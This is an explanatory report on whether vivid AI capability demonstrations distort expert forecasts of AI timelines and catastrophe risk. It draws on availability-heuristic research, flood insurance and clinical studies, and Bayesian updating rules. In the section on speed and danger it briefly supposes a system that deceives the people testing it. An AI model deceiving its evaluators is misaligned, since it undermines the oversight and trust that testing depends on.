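# Do vivid capability demonstrations distort expert judgments of AI risk and timelines?

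## What the question is and what would count as distortion

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when AI systems will reach a given level of ability and what may follow. Governments, companies and research funders plan around these forecasts, many of which rest on expert judgment. Experts sometimes revise their forecasts by a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, compares two large surveys of AI researchers, from 2022 and 2023. The median date for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, moved from 2060 to 2047. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought language models to a mass public.

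When expert forecasts move by thirteen years within a single year, the experts may simply be learning. People who see a machine do something they had thought was far off should change their minds. But psychologists have also found that a flood or a crash can raise people's estimate of a danger, which then falls back even though the danger itself never changed. If expert forecasts of AI follow this pattern, a policymaker who rewrites the plan after every shift is overreacting to news, but if they don't, one who waits for the excitement to pass is ignoring useful information.

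### Forecasts and forecasters

A capability demonstration is a public display of something an AI system can do, such as a model release, a benchmark (standard test) result or a solved problem. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters usually give either a median year, by which they think the chance is one half, or a probability by a fixed date. Many timelines are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, but definitions of the target vary, and forecasts vary with them. In the 2023 survey, the median for "full automation of labor", which requires economic deployment as well as ability, was 2116, 69 years later than the median for high-level machine intelligence. A risk estimate is a stated probability that AI causes a catastrophe of a given size by a given date.

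"Experts" here includes AI researchers, superforecasters and specialist forecasters. AI researchers study and build the systems, but most have no special practice at forecasting. Superforecasters have been highly accurate in forecasting tournaments but usually lack a technical background in AI. Specialist forecasters focus on AI progress, for instance by projecting trends in computing power and investment. These groups can learn different amounts from the same demonstration. A researcher who watched an ability emerge inside a laboratory has little left to learn when the company shows it to the public, so it would be odd for them to revise their judgments much at that point. A superforecaster who follows the field through newspapers may be hearing of the ability for the first time.

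### Judging by what comes to mind

When a striking event changes a forecast, people usually suspect the availability heuristic. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) proposed that people judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. This works fairly well because common things are generally easier to recall than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

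In one of their experiments, participants heard a recorded list of 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Some participants then wrote down every name they could remember, recalling on average 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the others. The other 99 judged whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. In another experiment, participants judged whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of a word. All five appear more often as the third letter, but 105 of the 152 participants chose the first for most of them. Paying participants for accuracy made no difference. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a successful 2016 replication of the letter study with about 2,900 participants.

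Answers in those tasks can be checked by counting the names or letters, but there is no such check for a one-off event such as the arrival of AGI. For unique events, Tversky and Kahneman offer observations instead of experiments. They describe a "temporary rise" in how likely an accident seems after passing an overturned car, or in how likely accidental nuclear war seems after watching a film about one. They add that they know of no reason to think political analysts or research psychologists are immune, which is a reasonable conjecture but still only a conjecture.

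Availability can also make an estimate too low. People judging an unprecedented event tend to construct a story that leads to it, and if they can't think of a plausible one, they conclude that the event is very unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman quote a 1962 study by Robert Kates, who found flood-plain managers "very much prisoners of their experience". The floods they had recently lived through set the upper limit on the losses they worried about. A forecaster who has never seen a machine do original mathematics may be in the same position. For that forecaster, a demonstration supplies the missing example, and raising the estimate in response corrects an error that availability had caused.

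The best-known application of the heuristic to real dangers has not held up well. In 1978 Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people to estimate annual US deaths from each of 41 causes. They concluded that people overestimate dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide, which newspapers cover heavily, and underestimate undramatic ones such as diabetes. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed their data together with later studies from Germany and Switzerland. The media overrepresented dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people reliably overestimated them only in the original data, and the pooled data were evidence against such a distortion. Pachur's further analyses suggest that people draw more on cases from their own social networks than on the news, so they may be discounting examples from a source they know to be skewed. AI experts could have less of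 this protection, because their colleagues talk about new models all week and so their social networks overlap with the news.

### Salience, vividness and fear

People easily confuse ease of recall with two of its causes, salience and vividness. Salience is how strongly an event draws attention, whatever its value as evidence. Surprise and contrast with the surroundings both produce it. Vividness depends on how someone presents information. In a widely used definition by the psychologists Nisbett and Ross, vivid material is emotionally interesting, concrete enough to provoke images, and close in time, in space or to the senses. A small gain on a hard benchmark can be very salient to AI researchers without being vivid, while a film of a robot folding laundry is vivid but may show nothing new.

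Experimenters have had a hard time showing that vivid information sways people more, though it seems obvious that it should. Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and judged the effect "weak if existent at all" (quoted in a later review, Blondé and Girandola's 2016 *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*). One defence was that laboratory experiments are the wrong test, because participants have only one message in front of them and know they should attend to it, whereas outside the laboratory a vivid message has to compete for attention. Frey and Eagly tested this in 1993 by leaving some listeners free to attend to whatever they liked. To their surprise, the vivid message persuaded those listeners less than the pallid one did.

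Smith and Shaffer's explanation, in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing* (2000), is that images help when they fit the argument and distract when they do not. In an experiment with 45 students, readers of a health message recalled about 6.5 of its arguments when the imagery fit, as in "bloody, bone-crushing accidents". They recalled about 4.2 when the imagery was irrelevant (alcohol slowing reactions "to a snail's pace") or absent.

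Blondé and Girandola then pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. Vivid messages shifted attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions by 0.39, or by 0.17 and 0.22 with outliers removed. The fit between image and argument did not explain the differences between studies, but recall did in the few studies that measured it, with larger effects when people remembered the material better. Taylor and Thompson therefore understated the effect, but only slightly. The participants were mostly students, and the experiments measured persuasion, typically about products and health, whereas a forecaster has to state a probability.

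Two other reviews deal more directly with danger. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 61 papers and found that anecdotes persuade more than statistics when people are emotionally engaged, for instance by a severe threat, and less when they are not. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (2025), a meta-analysis of environmental messages, links stories to higher perceived risk. A demonstration is closer to an anecdote than to a statistic, and AI catastrophe is a severe threat, so these results make distortion of risk estimates more plausible than the vividness literature alone would.

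Observers can also be misled, because someone who watches an impressive demonstration can easily assume that it must have swayed the experts. Blondé and Girandola describe two experiments in which people rated a vivid message as more persuasive than a dull one, although it did not change attitudes any more than the dull one did.

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) argues that people respond to a risk with both a judgment of its probability and severity and an immediate feeling, such as worry or dread. When the two diverge, the feeling often determines what people do. Feelings depend on how people picture the outcome and only slightly on its probability. The paper describes an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee in which participants named the most they would pay to avoid a $20 loss or a brief, painful electric shock. As the probability rose from 1% to 99%, the amount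 rose from $1 to $18 for the loss but only from $7 to $10 for the shock.

People's behaviour can change without a change in the probability they state. People who have been through a flood buy more flood insurance, even when researchers control for how likely those people think another flood is. Similarly, an AI researcher may sign an open letter or change jobs after a demonstration without revising any estimate. Finding out whether a forecast changed therefore requires asking for the forecast itself.

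### Three readings of a jump

Suppose a forecaster's median year for AGI moves from 2045 to 2038 after a demonstration. We can't tell from the size of the change whether it was justified, because that depends on what date all the evidence now supports, which nobody can observe directly. There are three possible explanations for the change, and each would leave different evidence.

| Reading | Date the evidence now supports | Later revisions | Accuracy |
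|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaction | Later than 2038, say 2041 | Drift back towards 2041 with no new evidence to justify it | Progress tends to come later than the new forecasts |
| Proportionate learning | About 2038 | No predictable direction | New forecasts beat the old ones and miss on both sides |
| Late correction of an earlier underestimate | 2038 or earlier | Further moves in the same direction, if the correction was incomplete | Progress had already been outrunning the old forecasts |

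In the case of floods, "decay" means the drift back shown in the overreaction row. A return to the old forecast does not prove decay, because the forecaster may have been responding to evidence both times. If progress slowed in the months after the demonstration, for example, that would be a reason to move back towards 2045. AI news arrives almost weekly, so new evidence makes nearly every individual case hard to interpret, and the tests need many forecasts and many events.

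Overreacting can also be better than not reacting. In the example, a forecaster who moved to 2038 when the evidence supported 2041 is off by three years, while one who stayed at 2045 is off by four. If experts were found to overreact, that would be a reason to trim their revisions, but a poor reason to prefer their earlier forecasts.

Late correction is the hardest of the three to recognise because the revision looks like an overreaction to the demonstration. If steady progress had already justified a forecast of 2040, and the demonstration itself justified moving that two years earlier, a forecaster who moves from 2045 to 2038 has arrived at the right date. Two of the seven years come from the demonstration, and the other five come from earlier evidence that it prompted the forecaster to take in. If the correction is complete, later revisions will show no trend, just as they would after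 proportionate learning. The sign of late correction is an earlier record in which AI systems kept reaching milestones sooner than forecasters expected.

Demonstrations can also disappoint. A model that falls short of its developer's promises, or fails at a problem forecasters expected it to solve, is evidence for longer timelines. As with successes, forecasters may overreact, pushing their dates out too far and later pulling them back in, or they may be making a late correction, giving up an optimism that the evidence had already stopped supporting. Comparing reactions to successes and disappointments provides a check for distortion. If forecasters move their dates sharply after a success but barely move them after an equally surprising failure, their dates will drift earlier even when progress is no faster than they expected.

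### Speed and danger

Risk estimates need a separate test from timeline estimates, because a demonstration can be good evidence of how fast AI is advancing but poor evidence of how dangerous it will be. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and about risk.

Expectations about timelines affect estimates of risk. Leaving aside catastrophes that weaker systems might cause, the probability that advanced AI causes a catastrophe by some date is the probability that such AI exists early enough to do so, multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if it does. A forecaster who puts these at 40% and 10% should estimate the risk at 4%. If an AI then produces a mathematical proof, the forecaster might reasonably raise the first number to 50%. If the proof gives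 no reason to change the second number, the risk should rise to 5%. The effect is smaller still for a distant date by which the forecaster already thought advanced AI 90% likely, because raising that to 95% takes the risk from 9% to 9.5%.

If this forecaster's near-term estimate goes from 4% to 10% instead, the probability of catastrophe given advanced AI must have doubled, from 10% to 20%, and it is fair to ask what in the demonstration justified that. An astonishing proof is direct evidence only about the speed of progress, though faster progress can also raise the risk by leaving less time to build safeguards. Other demonstrations bear on danger directly, as when a system deceives the people testing it, and might warrant a large change in the risk estimate with hardly any change in the timeline.

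## How perceived danger rises and fades after floods, accidents and medical emergencies

Much of the evidence that perceived danger rises after a disaster and then fades comes from flood insurance. Standard home insurance in the United States excludes flood damage, so homeowners decide every year whether to buy a separate policy. The federal government sets the price, which barely changes after a flood. So if more people buy policies afterward, they may well think another flood has become more likely.

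Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood insurance purchases in communities covering most of the US population from 1990 to 2007, a period with 643 large regional floods. He compared each community's purchases with their level in the year before a flood, adjusting for its state's general trend. Purchases were flat before floods. They rose to 8% above the level of the year before in the year of a flood, peaked at 9% above it the following year, and then declined steadily until, after nine years, Gallagher could no longer distinguish them from the starting level. The pattern repeated when a second flood hit the same place.

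The danger itself probably did not change. Gallagher assumes that each community has a constant yearly chance of flooding, which is broadly the view of the agencies that draw the flood maps and set the premiums. Gallagher also found no sign that a flood in one year makes another more likely the next year. Residents could already consult those maps and decades of flood records, so one more flood gave them little new information.

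Purchases also rose in communities that stayed dry but shared a local television market with a flooded one. The increase was about 3%, a third as much as in flooded places, and lasted six years. Within a market, distance from the flood made no difference, even though a market can be very large (the one around Minneapolis stretches for over 400 miles). People also didn't respond more when the flooded county had a flood history like their own, although they should learn more about their own risk from such a flood. Local stations ran about three times as many stories on large floods when part of their market had flooded. These findings come closer than any other flood evidence to showing an effect of salience alone.

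### Learning with a short memory

Perceived flood risk can rationally rise after a flood and then fall, because years without a flood are also evidence. Gallagher tested this with a model of a homeowner who estimates the yearly chance of a flood from the historical record. After t years containing S floods, the estimate is (S + α) / (t + α + β), where α and β represent the homeowner's belief before seeing any records. Ignoring α and β, a homeowner with 50 years of records and five floods puts the chance at 5/50, or 10%. A new flood the next year raises it to 6/51, just under 12%. Nine dry years then bring it back to 6/60, or 10%.

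This model does not fit the insurance data well, because it generally predicts a smaller jump and a slower decline than homeowners showed. The fit improves if we assume that homeowners give less weight to older years. If each year counts 80% as much as the year after it, the same homeowner's estimate jumps from 10% to 28% after a flood and falls back below 10% after five dry years.

People may underweight old floods because they forget them, or because they never knew about them. About 5.5% of residents move in or out of a typical county each year, and newcomers may know only the floods since they arrived. Gallagher found that a model that assumes this could often match the data without any forgetting. The direct evidence on migration is mixed. Flood insurance purchases fell back faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones, but counties with many newcomers did not differ significantly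 from those with few. The data also fit the availability heuristic, so we can't tell from the shape of the curve which process produced it. Similarly, if the mix of experts changes between surveys, the average forecast can rise or fall without anyone changing their mind.

Researchers also disagree about whether the pattern shows overreaction after a disaster or underreaction before it. In Gallagher's model, homeowners who discount old floods tend to underestimate the danger in quiet times. Keeping them insured at the level they choose just after a flood would therefore probably make them better off, though most pay 30–40% more than their expected losses and some may overinsure. Homeowners who had been underinsured belatedly corrected this after the flood, then became underinsured again as their sense of danger faded.

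### Reminders and new information

Insurance requirements may explain part of the pattern. Kousky (2017) pointed out in *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?* that people who accept federal disaster aid must keep flood insurance. The requirement lasts at least three years, and the rise in purchases that Kousky found after hurricanes also lasted about three years.

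In *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery*, Petkov and Ortega (2024) separated the effect of this rule from changes in belief. They studied New York after Hurricane Sandy struck in October 2012, comparing the official flood zone, where the yearly chance of flooding is at least 1%, with the strip up to 250 metres outside it. Sandy flooded 87% of the houses in the zone and 32% of those in the strip. Before the storm, neighbourhoods mostly inside the zone had about 76 flood insurance policies per 100 houses, and those mostly in the strip had about 26.

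Purchases inside the zone rose by about 45% in the year after the storm, but the increase had vanished by the fourth year. In the strip, they rose by about 85% and were still at that level in 2021, when the data end. Petkov and Ortega (2025) report the same contrast in *Learning from experience*, the published version of the study.

The types of policy explain much of the difference. Between 50% and 70% of the increase inside the zone came from a cheap group policy that the government ties to disaster aid. When it ran out after three years, households had to buy a much more expensive policy or go without, and most went without. In the strip, where the government required nobody to buy insurance, nearly all of the increase came from a low-cost policy available only outside the zone, and purchases rose most where the most houses had flooded.

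Petkov and Ortega conclude that people in the strip just outside the flood zone had learned something. These homeowners had reason to think they were safe until water came into their homes, so the storm gave them new information about their own risk. Homeowners inside the zone could already see from the flood map that they were at risk, so for them the storm was mainly a reminder of a known danger. The effect of a reminder should fade as attention moves elsewhere, while the effect of new information can last.

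The New York evidence supports this distinction but is not a clean test of it. The aid rule accounts for much of the fade inside the zone, and cheap policies made it easier for people outside to stay insured. New draft flood maps, released a few months after the storm, could also have driven purchases in the strip. Petkov and Ortega found no sign that they did, but call the evidence inconclusive.

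But the aid rule cannot explain the whole pattern elsewhere. Gallagher's dry communities lay outside the official disaster areas and had no flood damage to claim for, yet their purchases also rose and fell. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke (2023), in *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households*, looked only at places where insurance is voluntary. They found a 7% rise in adoption in the year after a disaster declaration. The rise shrank over time and was gone after five years, or sooner in inland states.

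That seems to conflict with the lasting rise just outside New York's flood zone, where insurance was also voluntary. The results probably differ because disaster declarations cover whole counties, and most of a county usually stays dry. In Gallagher's data, a flood damaged public property in only 32% of the communities in a declared county. A county-wide average therefore combines a few households that learned something about their own homes with many that were only reminded of the risk.

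A lasting reaction doesn't prove learning either. Rickard (2024), in *Sheltering from Climate Risks*, combined flood insurance records with data on Facebook friendships and found that people buy more insurance after floods hit places where their friends live. The response was highly persistent, although a flood in a friend's town may be very weak evidence about the risk on one's own street. Friends might pass on useful facts, such as what ordinary home insurance doesn't cover, or people might remember a friend's misfortune longer than a news report. The second possibility fits Pachur's finding that people judge risks more from their own social networks than from the media. Some persistence also comes from the type of action people take. A few households in Rickard's data raised their homes above flood level, a change that remains in place even if the owners later change their minds about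 the risk.

### Do professionals react in the same way?

Emergency doctors are trained to assess danger and have written guidelines to help them. Ly (2021), in *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*, examined 416,720 visits to US veterans' hospitals by patients with shortness of breath. This symptom is occasionally a sign of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and doctors tested 9% of these patients for it. In the ten days after diagnosing a clot, doctors were 1.4 percentage points more likely to test other patients for one, a relative increase of about 15%.

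The later patients were no different in age or recorded risk. The doctors' reaction was specific to the danger they had just seen. They did not order more thyroid tests or hand X-rays after diagnosing a clot, and they did not test more for clots after diagnosing a collapsed lung.

Ly found no significant increase over the next 50 days, but the estimates for those days are too imprecise to rule out a rise as large as the first one. Over the 60 days after a diagnosis, testing was 0.9 points higher than in the 60 days before. A rise confined to the first ten days would have produced an average increase of only about 0.2 points, so some of the increase probably lasted longer. Ly also could not tell whether doctors tested too much after a diagnosis or had tested too little before it.

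A study of Canadian doctors found a reaction that lasted much longer. Warfarin prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat, but it can cause serious bleeding. *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues, 2006) covers 530 Ontario doctors who had a patient admitted to hospital with a major bleed while taking the drug. For each doctor, the researchers compared another patient treated shortly before the bleed with one treated afterwards. The odds of prescribing warfarin were 21% lower in the first 90 days after the bleed, 40% lower in the next 90, and still 28% lower nine to twelve months after the bleed.

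When the drop was largest, about 36% of patients received warfarin instead of 48%. A single bleed was a poor reason to withhold the drug, because clinical trials had already shown that it prevents strokes and more than 90% of these patients were at high risk of one.

The researchers also looked at 704 doctors who had a patient suffer a stroke while not taking warfarin. These doctors did not prescribe significantly more warfarin afterwards, though the study was too small to detect an increase of less than about 30% in the odds of prescribing it. A stroke is at least as dramatic as a bleed, so ease of recall does not fully explain the difference. Choudhry and colleagues suggest that doctors regret harm from a treatment they gave more than harm from withholding one. Forecasters' reactions would be similarly one-sided if they responded to AI successes but not to failures.

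Company managers show the clearest rise and fall in perceived danger. Dessaint and Matray (2017), in *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, studied US firms with headquarters close to, but outside, the area damaged by one of 15 major hurricanes. Firms hold cash partly to protect against sudden losses, so the researchers treated changes in cash as a sign of how much risk managers perceived. Compared with firms farther away, those near the damage increased their cash by 1.1 percentage points of total assets, or about $15 million on average. Their cash grew during the first year after the hurricane and returned to its earlier level during the second. Mentions of hurricane risk in their filings rose and fell in the same way.

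Dessaint and Matray argue that learning cannot explain this temporary increase in cash. Hurricanes have struck the US mainland at a roughly steady rate since 1850, and one strike does not make another more likely. If managers had underestimated the risk and a nearby hurricane corrected them, they should have kept the extra cash for many years, because a year or two without a rare event is almost no evidence of how rare it is. Instead, the increase reversed after only 21 months. Local economic disruption is also an unlikely cause, since exposed firms far from the damage increased their cash too, as did US firms in earthquake zones after violent earthquakes abroad.

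They also note that a direct hit cost a firm about $14 million in market value on average, while the yearly chance of one was only 6%. This is weaker evidence of a mistake than the reversal is, because a firm that wants to be able to absorb a $14 million loss may need to hold about that much however unlikely the loss is.

Investors also react to nearby disasters. Fich and Xu (2025), in *Do salient climatic risks affect shareholder voting?*, analysed 357,649 votes on environmental proposals and found that mutual funds based in areas hit by a hurricane were more likely to support such proposals immediately afterwards, even at companies the hurricane had not affected. Alok and Niti, in *Saliency Bias In Mutual Fund Portfolios And Its Implications*, found that fund managers near a disaster zone cut their holdings in firms there more than distant managers did. They found that better local information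 does not explain the difference, and they attribute it to salience.

Professional experience doesn't prevent people from reacting to a recent event. But these studies all measured decisions, and none collected probability estimates from the professionals. A doctor might order a test out of worry, without believing that a clot has become more likely. Insurance purchases have the same weakness as evidence of belief. AI forecasts are at least stated as probabilities or dates, so researchers don't have to infer beliefs from behaviour.

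### How far the comparison with AI holds

The studies do not point to any standard rate at which reactions fade.

| People and event | Largest change | How long it lasted | New information about the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded US communities (Gallagher) | Policies up 9% | About nine years | Little |
| Dry communities in the same television market (Gallagher) | Policies up about 3% | Six years | Very little |
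| Areas with voluntary insurance after a disaster declaration (Choi and colleagues) | Policies up 7% | Less than five years | For some households |
| New York's flood zone (Petkov and Ortega) | Policies up 45% | Three years | Little |
| Just outside New York's flood zone (Petkov and Ortega) | Policies up 85% | At least nine years | Yes, for many |
| Doctors after diagnosing a lung clot (Ly) | Testing up 15% | Ten days, possibly longer | Little |
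| Doctors after a patient's bleed (Choudhry and colleagues) | Odds of prescribing down 40% | At least a year | Little |
| Managers near a hurricane (Dessaint and Matray) | Cash up by 1.1% of assets | Under two years | Very little |

New information produced the longest-lasting change in the table, but the Ontario doctors reacted for at least a year to an event that gave them little information. How long an AI forecast stays changed after a capability demonstration is therefore only weak evidence of whether the change was justified.

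The biggest difference between floods and AI is that the chance of a flood or hurricane stays roughly the same from year to year. If insurance purchases jump and then return to where they began while the danger has not changed, people were wrong either at the peak or at the baseline. Researchers lack that fixed point of comparison for AI, because AI systems keep getting more capable and the forecast that the evidence supports keeps changing.

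Later progress can hide an overreaction to a demonstration. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2040. A demonstration justifies raising that to 35%, but the forecaster goes to 45%. Over the next year, ordinary progress justifies another ten points, while the forecaster's excitement wears off completely. The forecast is still 45%, which is now justified. Anyone looking only at the forecasts would see one jump and no reversal, and would mistake the overreaction for sound learning.

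Homeowners whose concern fades after a flood face the same danger as before. But if AI has continued to advance as fast as the evidence suggested it would, a forecaster who goes back to last year's estimate has discarded the demonstration and everything since. Homeowners may increasingly be in this position too. Gallagher assumes that flood risk was constant in the years up to 2007, while Choi and colleagues expect disaster-scale floods to become more frequent as the climate warms. If they do, people who return to their old level of insurance will be more underinsured each time.

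One more flood barely changes the long-run chance of flooding, but when an AI system solves a problem for the first time, the ability exists from then on and later systems can usually build on it. A demonstration of a new ability is therefore more like Hurricane Sandy reaching houses outside the flood zone than like another flood in a town with a long record of them. A polished film of an ability that researchers already know about is closer to television coverage of a distant flood.

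A demonstration can remind a researcher of an ability they already knew about, as a flood reminds homeowners inside the flood zone of their risk. It can also give new information to a superforecaster who did not know of the ability, as a flood does to homeowners just outside the zone. An average over both groups of experts will mix the two reactions, as county-level insurance figures do.

AI demonstrations also come much more often than floods, and studies have found different effects of repetition. Managers increased their firms' cash the first and second time a hurricane struck nearby, but not after that. Homeowners reacted to each new flood, and Choi and colleagues found a substantially larger response when there had also been a flood the year before. AI forecasters may stop reacting to new releases, including some that matter, if they behave like the managers, while each release could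 renew their reaction before the last one fades if they behave like the homeowners.

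## How far a rational forecaster should move

Probability theory provides a standard for judging AI forecasts even when there is no constant danger to compare them with and nobody knows the right answer. It determines how far forecasters should revise their estimates in response to evidence of a given strength. It also implies patterns that a series of good forecasts should follow, whatever the evidence was.

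### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in response to evidence. It is simplest when we use odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. The rule is then:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is going to happen than if it isn't.

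Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2030, and an AI system then solves a famous problem. The forecaster thinks there was an 80% chance of this happening by now if AGI is coming by 2030, and a 40% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds double from 1/4 to 1/2, and the probability rises from 20% to 33%.

If the forecaster jumps to 60% instead, the odds go from 1/4 to 3/2, which implies a likelihood ratio of 6. To defend that jump, the forecaster would have to argue that the solution had only about a 13% chance of appearing by now if AGI is not coming by 2030. That probability is hard to estimate for a real feat, but people who disagree about the jump can focus their argument on it.

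The formula does not include how impressive the feat was. If the forecaster was sure it would have happened by now either way, the ratio is 1 and the forecast should stay at 20%. The forecaster should also count the same evidence only once. If two independent demonstrations each have a ratio of 2, their combined ratio is 4, which moves the forecast from 20% to 50%. But if the second shows the same ability in a different product, the first already made it likely, so its own ratio is close to 1.

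### Why expected news should not move a forecast

The forecaster in this example could have worked out both possible revisions in advance. A solution would raise the forecast to 33%. The lack of one, with a likelihood ratio of 20%/60%, or 1/3, would lower it to about 8%. By the forecaster's numbers, the chance of a solution was 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40%, or 48%. The average of the revised forecasts, weighted by their chances, is 0.48 × 33.3% + 0.52 × 7.7%, or 20%, which is the original forecast.

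A rational forecaster's probability today equals the expected value of their probability tomorrow. If they expected tomorrow's forecast to average 25%, they would already have a reason to say 25% today.

Large increases must therefore be fairly rare. Suppose a forecaster's probability is p, and they think there is a chance q that it will ever reach k times p. If it reaches kp, its expected value after that is still kp. If it never does, it still can't fall below zero. So p must be at least q × kp, and q is at most 1/k. A forecaster at 20% should see at most a one in three chance of ever reaching 60%, and a forecaster at 1% should see at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 10%.

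A perfectly rational forecaster who starts at 20% has up to a one-in-three chance of moving to 60%, so a single jump of this kind doesn't prove a mistake. That maximum is much lower for people who start with very small probabilities.

### When the gut catches up with the head

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that many people, himself included, break these rules when a new AI model comes out. His 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* describes people who try a model, are impressed, and become much more worried about catastrophe. That makes sense if the model surprised them. But Carlsmith had expected language models to improve quickly, and he still reacted at a gut level as if he had learned something when he tried the latest ones. Soon afterwards, he read a paper about 25 AI agents living in a simulated world and felt more inclined to believe that he lived in a simulation himself,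 even though a year earlier he would have said that he was very likely to see such a simulation one day.

He suspects that people judge a distant possibility without really imagining it. Suppose someone in 2023 thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, then hypothetical, will be "scary smart". If they would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% after seeing such a model and at 10% otherwise, their estimate should already be 42% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%). But in advance they guess that a scary smart model would only raise their estimate to 20%, so they say 18%. The model then turns out to be scary smart, as they expected, and they jump to 50%.

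Carlsmith found a similar problem in his own work. In 2021 he estimated a 5% risk of AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then, which implies a risk of about 8% if such AI arrives. He realised that if he were facing such machines, he would be far more frightened than an 8% risk would justify, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate. By the 1/k bound, he should have thought that estimate had less than a 50% chance of ever more than doubling.

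If someone can predict that they will be more worried later, either today's estimate is too low or the later one will be too high. The rule doesn't determine which. A person with a flying phobia knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane, and they shouldn't raise their estimate today because of that. Carlsmith calls the choice between the two estimates a judgment call but tends to trust his later self, who will have seen more. That is reasonable when getting closer to the danger provides information. But the managers who hoarded cash after a nearby hurricane saw the danger up close and learned almost nothing about how often hurricanes strike.

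Gut reactions can also be too weak. Carlsmith notes that when machines finally do something people had feared, it can seem ordinary because it happens in the ordinary world, and people get used to it quickly.

Some predictable increases are legitimate because the rule restricts only the average revision, so an increase can still be more likely than a decrease. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with two examples. In one, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. You think the waterfall would have a 10% chance of killing you, so your risk of death is now 8%. There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign and your estimate will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that you will see the sign and your estimate will fall to zero.

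The other example is a car trip that might be cancelled. Your chance of having an accident today rises as the departure time approaches and the trip is still on, then falls during the drive as less of the journey remains. Researchers saw the same rise and fall after floods, and here it involves no mistake. A forecaster who thinks AGI is likely, and that it will probably turn out to be safe, should expect their risk estimate to rise and then fall in the same way.

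In the boat example, the justified increase is small, from 8% to 10%. A passenger who sees no sign and jumps to 50% must either have new evidence that the waterfall is big or have got one of the two estimates wrong. The mistake may be in the old estimate. Carlsmith discusses a sceptic who had put the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.00002%. By the bound, that person should have at most a one in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1%. But if the original number was unreasonable, Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and adopting the better one immediately, without trying to stay consistent with the old one.

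### Why median dates can drift

Many surveys ask for a median year instead of a probability, and the median doesn't have to follow the same rule. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that current methods will produce AGI in 2032 and a 60% chance that AGI will take until 2070. The median is 2070, because the probability doesn't reach one half until then. Next year's results will either raise the 40% to 60% or lower it to 20%, with equal chances. The average of the two is still 40%, as the rule requires.

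The median, however, will either drop to 2032 or stay at 2070, so its expected value is 2051. The forecaster can predict today that their median will move 19 years earlier on average, and that it won't move later, even though they are updating their probabilities correctly.

In this example, raising the probability of the early date from 49% to 51% would also bring the median forward by 38 years. Real forecasts spread the probability over many years, so their medians move more smoothly. But a thirteen-year shift in the median, like the one between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, still doesn't show how much the underlying probabilities changed.

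A forecaster's median date for AGI can move later just because time passes. If they think AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, their median is about 14 years away, and each year without AGI moves that date back by a year. Even for probabilities, the rule applies only to a fixed event such as "AGI by 2040", because "AGI within ten years" is a different event in each survey.

### Movement and uncertainty

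People who keep changing their minds should, on average, become more certain. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned this idea into a test that doesn't require knowing what the evidence was. They measure belief movement as the sum of squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Forecasters may be overreacting if their average movement exceeds their average reduction in uncertainty, and underreacting if it is smaller.

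Suppose a forecaster goes from 20% to 60% after a demonstration and then back down to 35%. The forecast has moved a lot: the squared changes add up to 0.4² + 0.25², or 0.2225. But uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), has increased from 0.16 to 0.2275.

That much movement on a single path doesn't prove the forecaster made a mistake, because the equality only holds on average. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone watching two coin tosses and estimating the chance that both will be heads. They start at 25%. If the first toss is heads, they go to 50%, and if the second is tails, they drop to zero. Their movement is then 5/16, although their initial uncertainty was only 3/16. Someone who makes no mistakes will see this sequence a quarter of the time. Average movement still equals initial uncertainty because half the time the first toss is tails, and the movement is only 1/16.

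A single sequence of forecasts can be strong evidence of irrationality if it swings enough. For a forecast that starts at 20%, one of Augenblick and Rabin's formulas implies that a rational forecaster has less than a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.2. Switching between 20% and 60% fourteen times would exceed that. There is no equivalent lower limit, because the evidence on any one question may have arrived in many tiny pieces.

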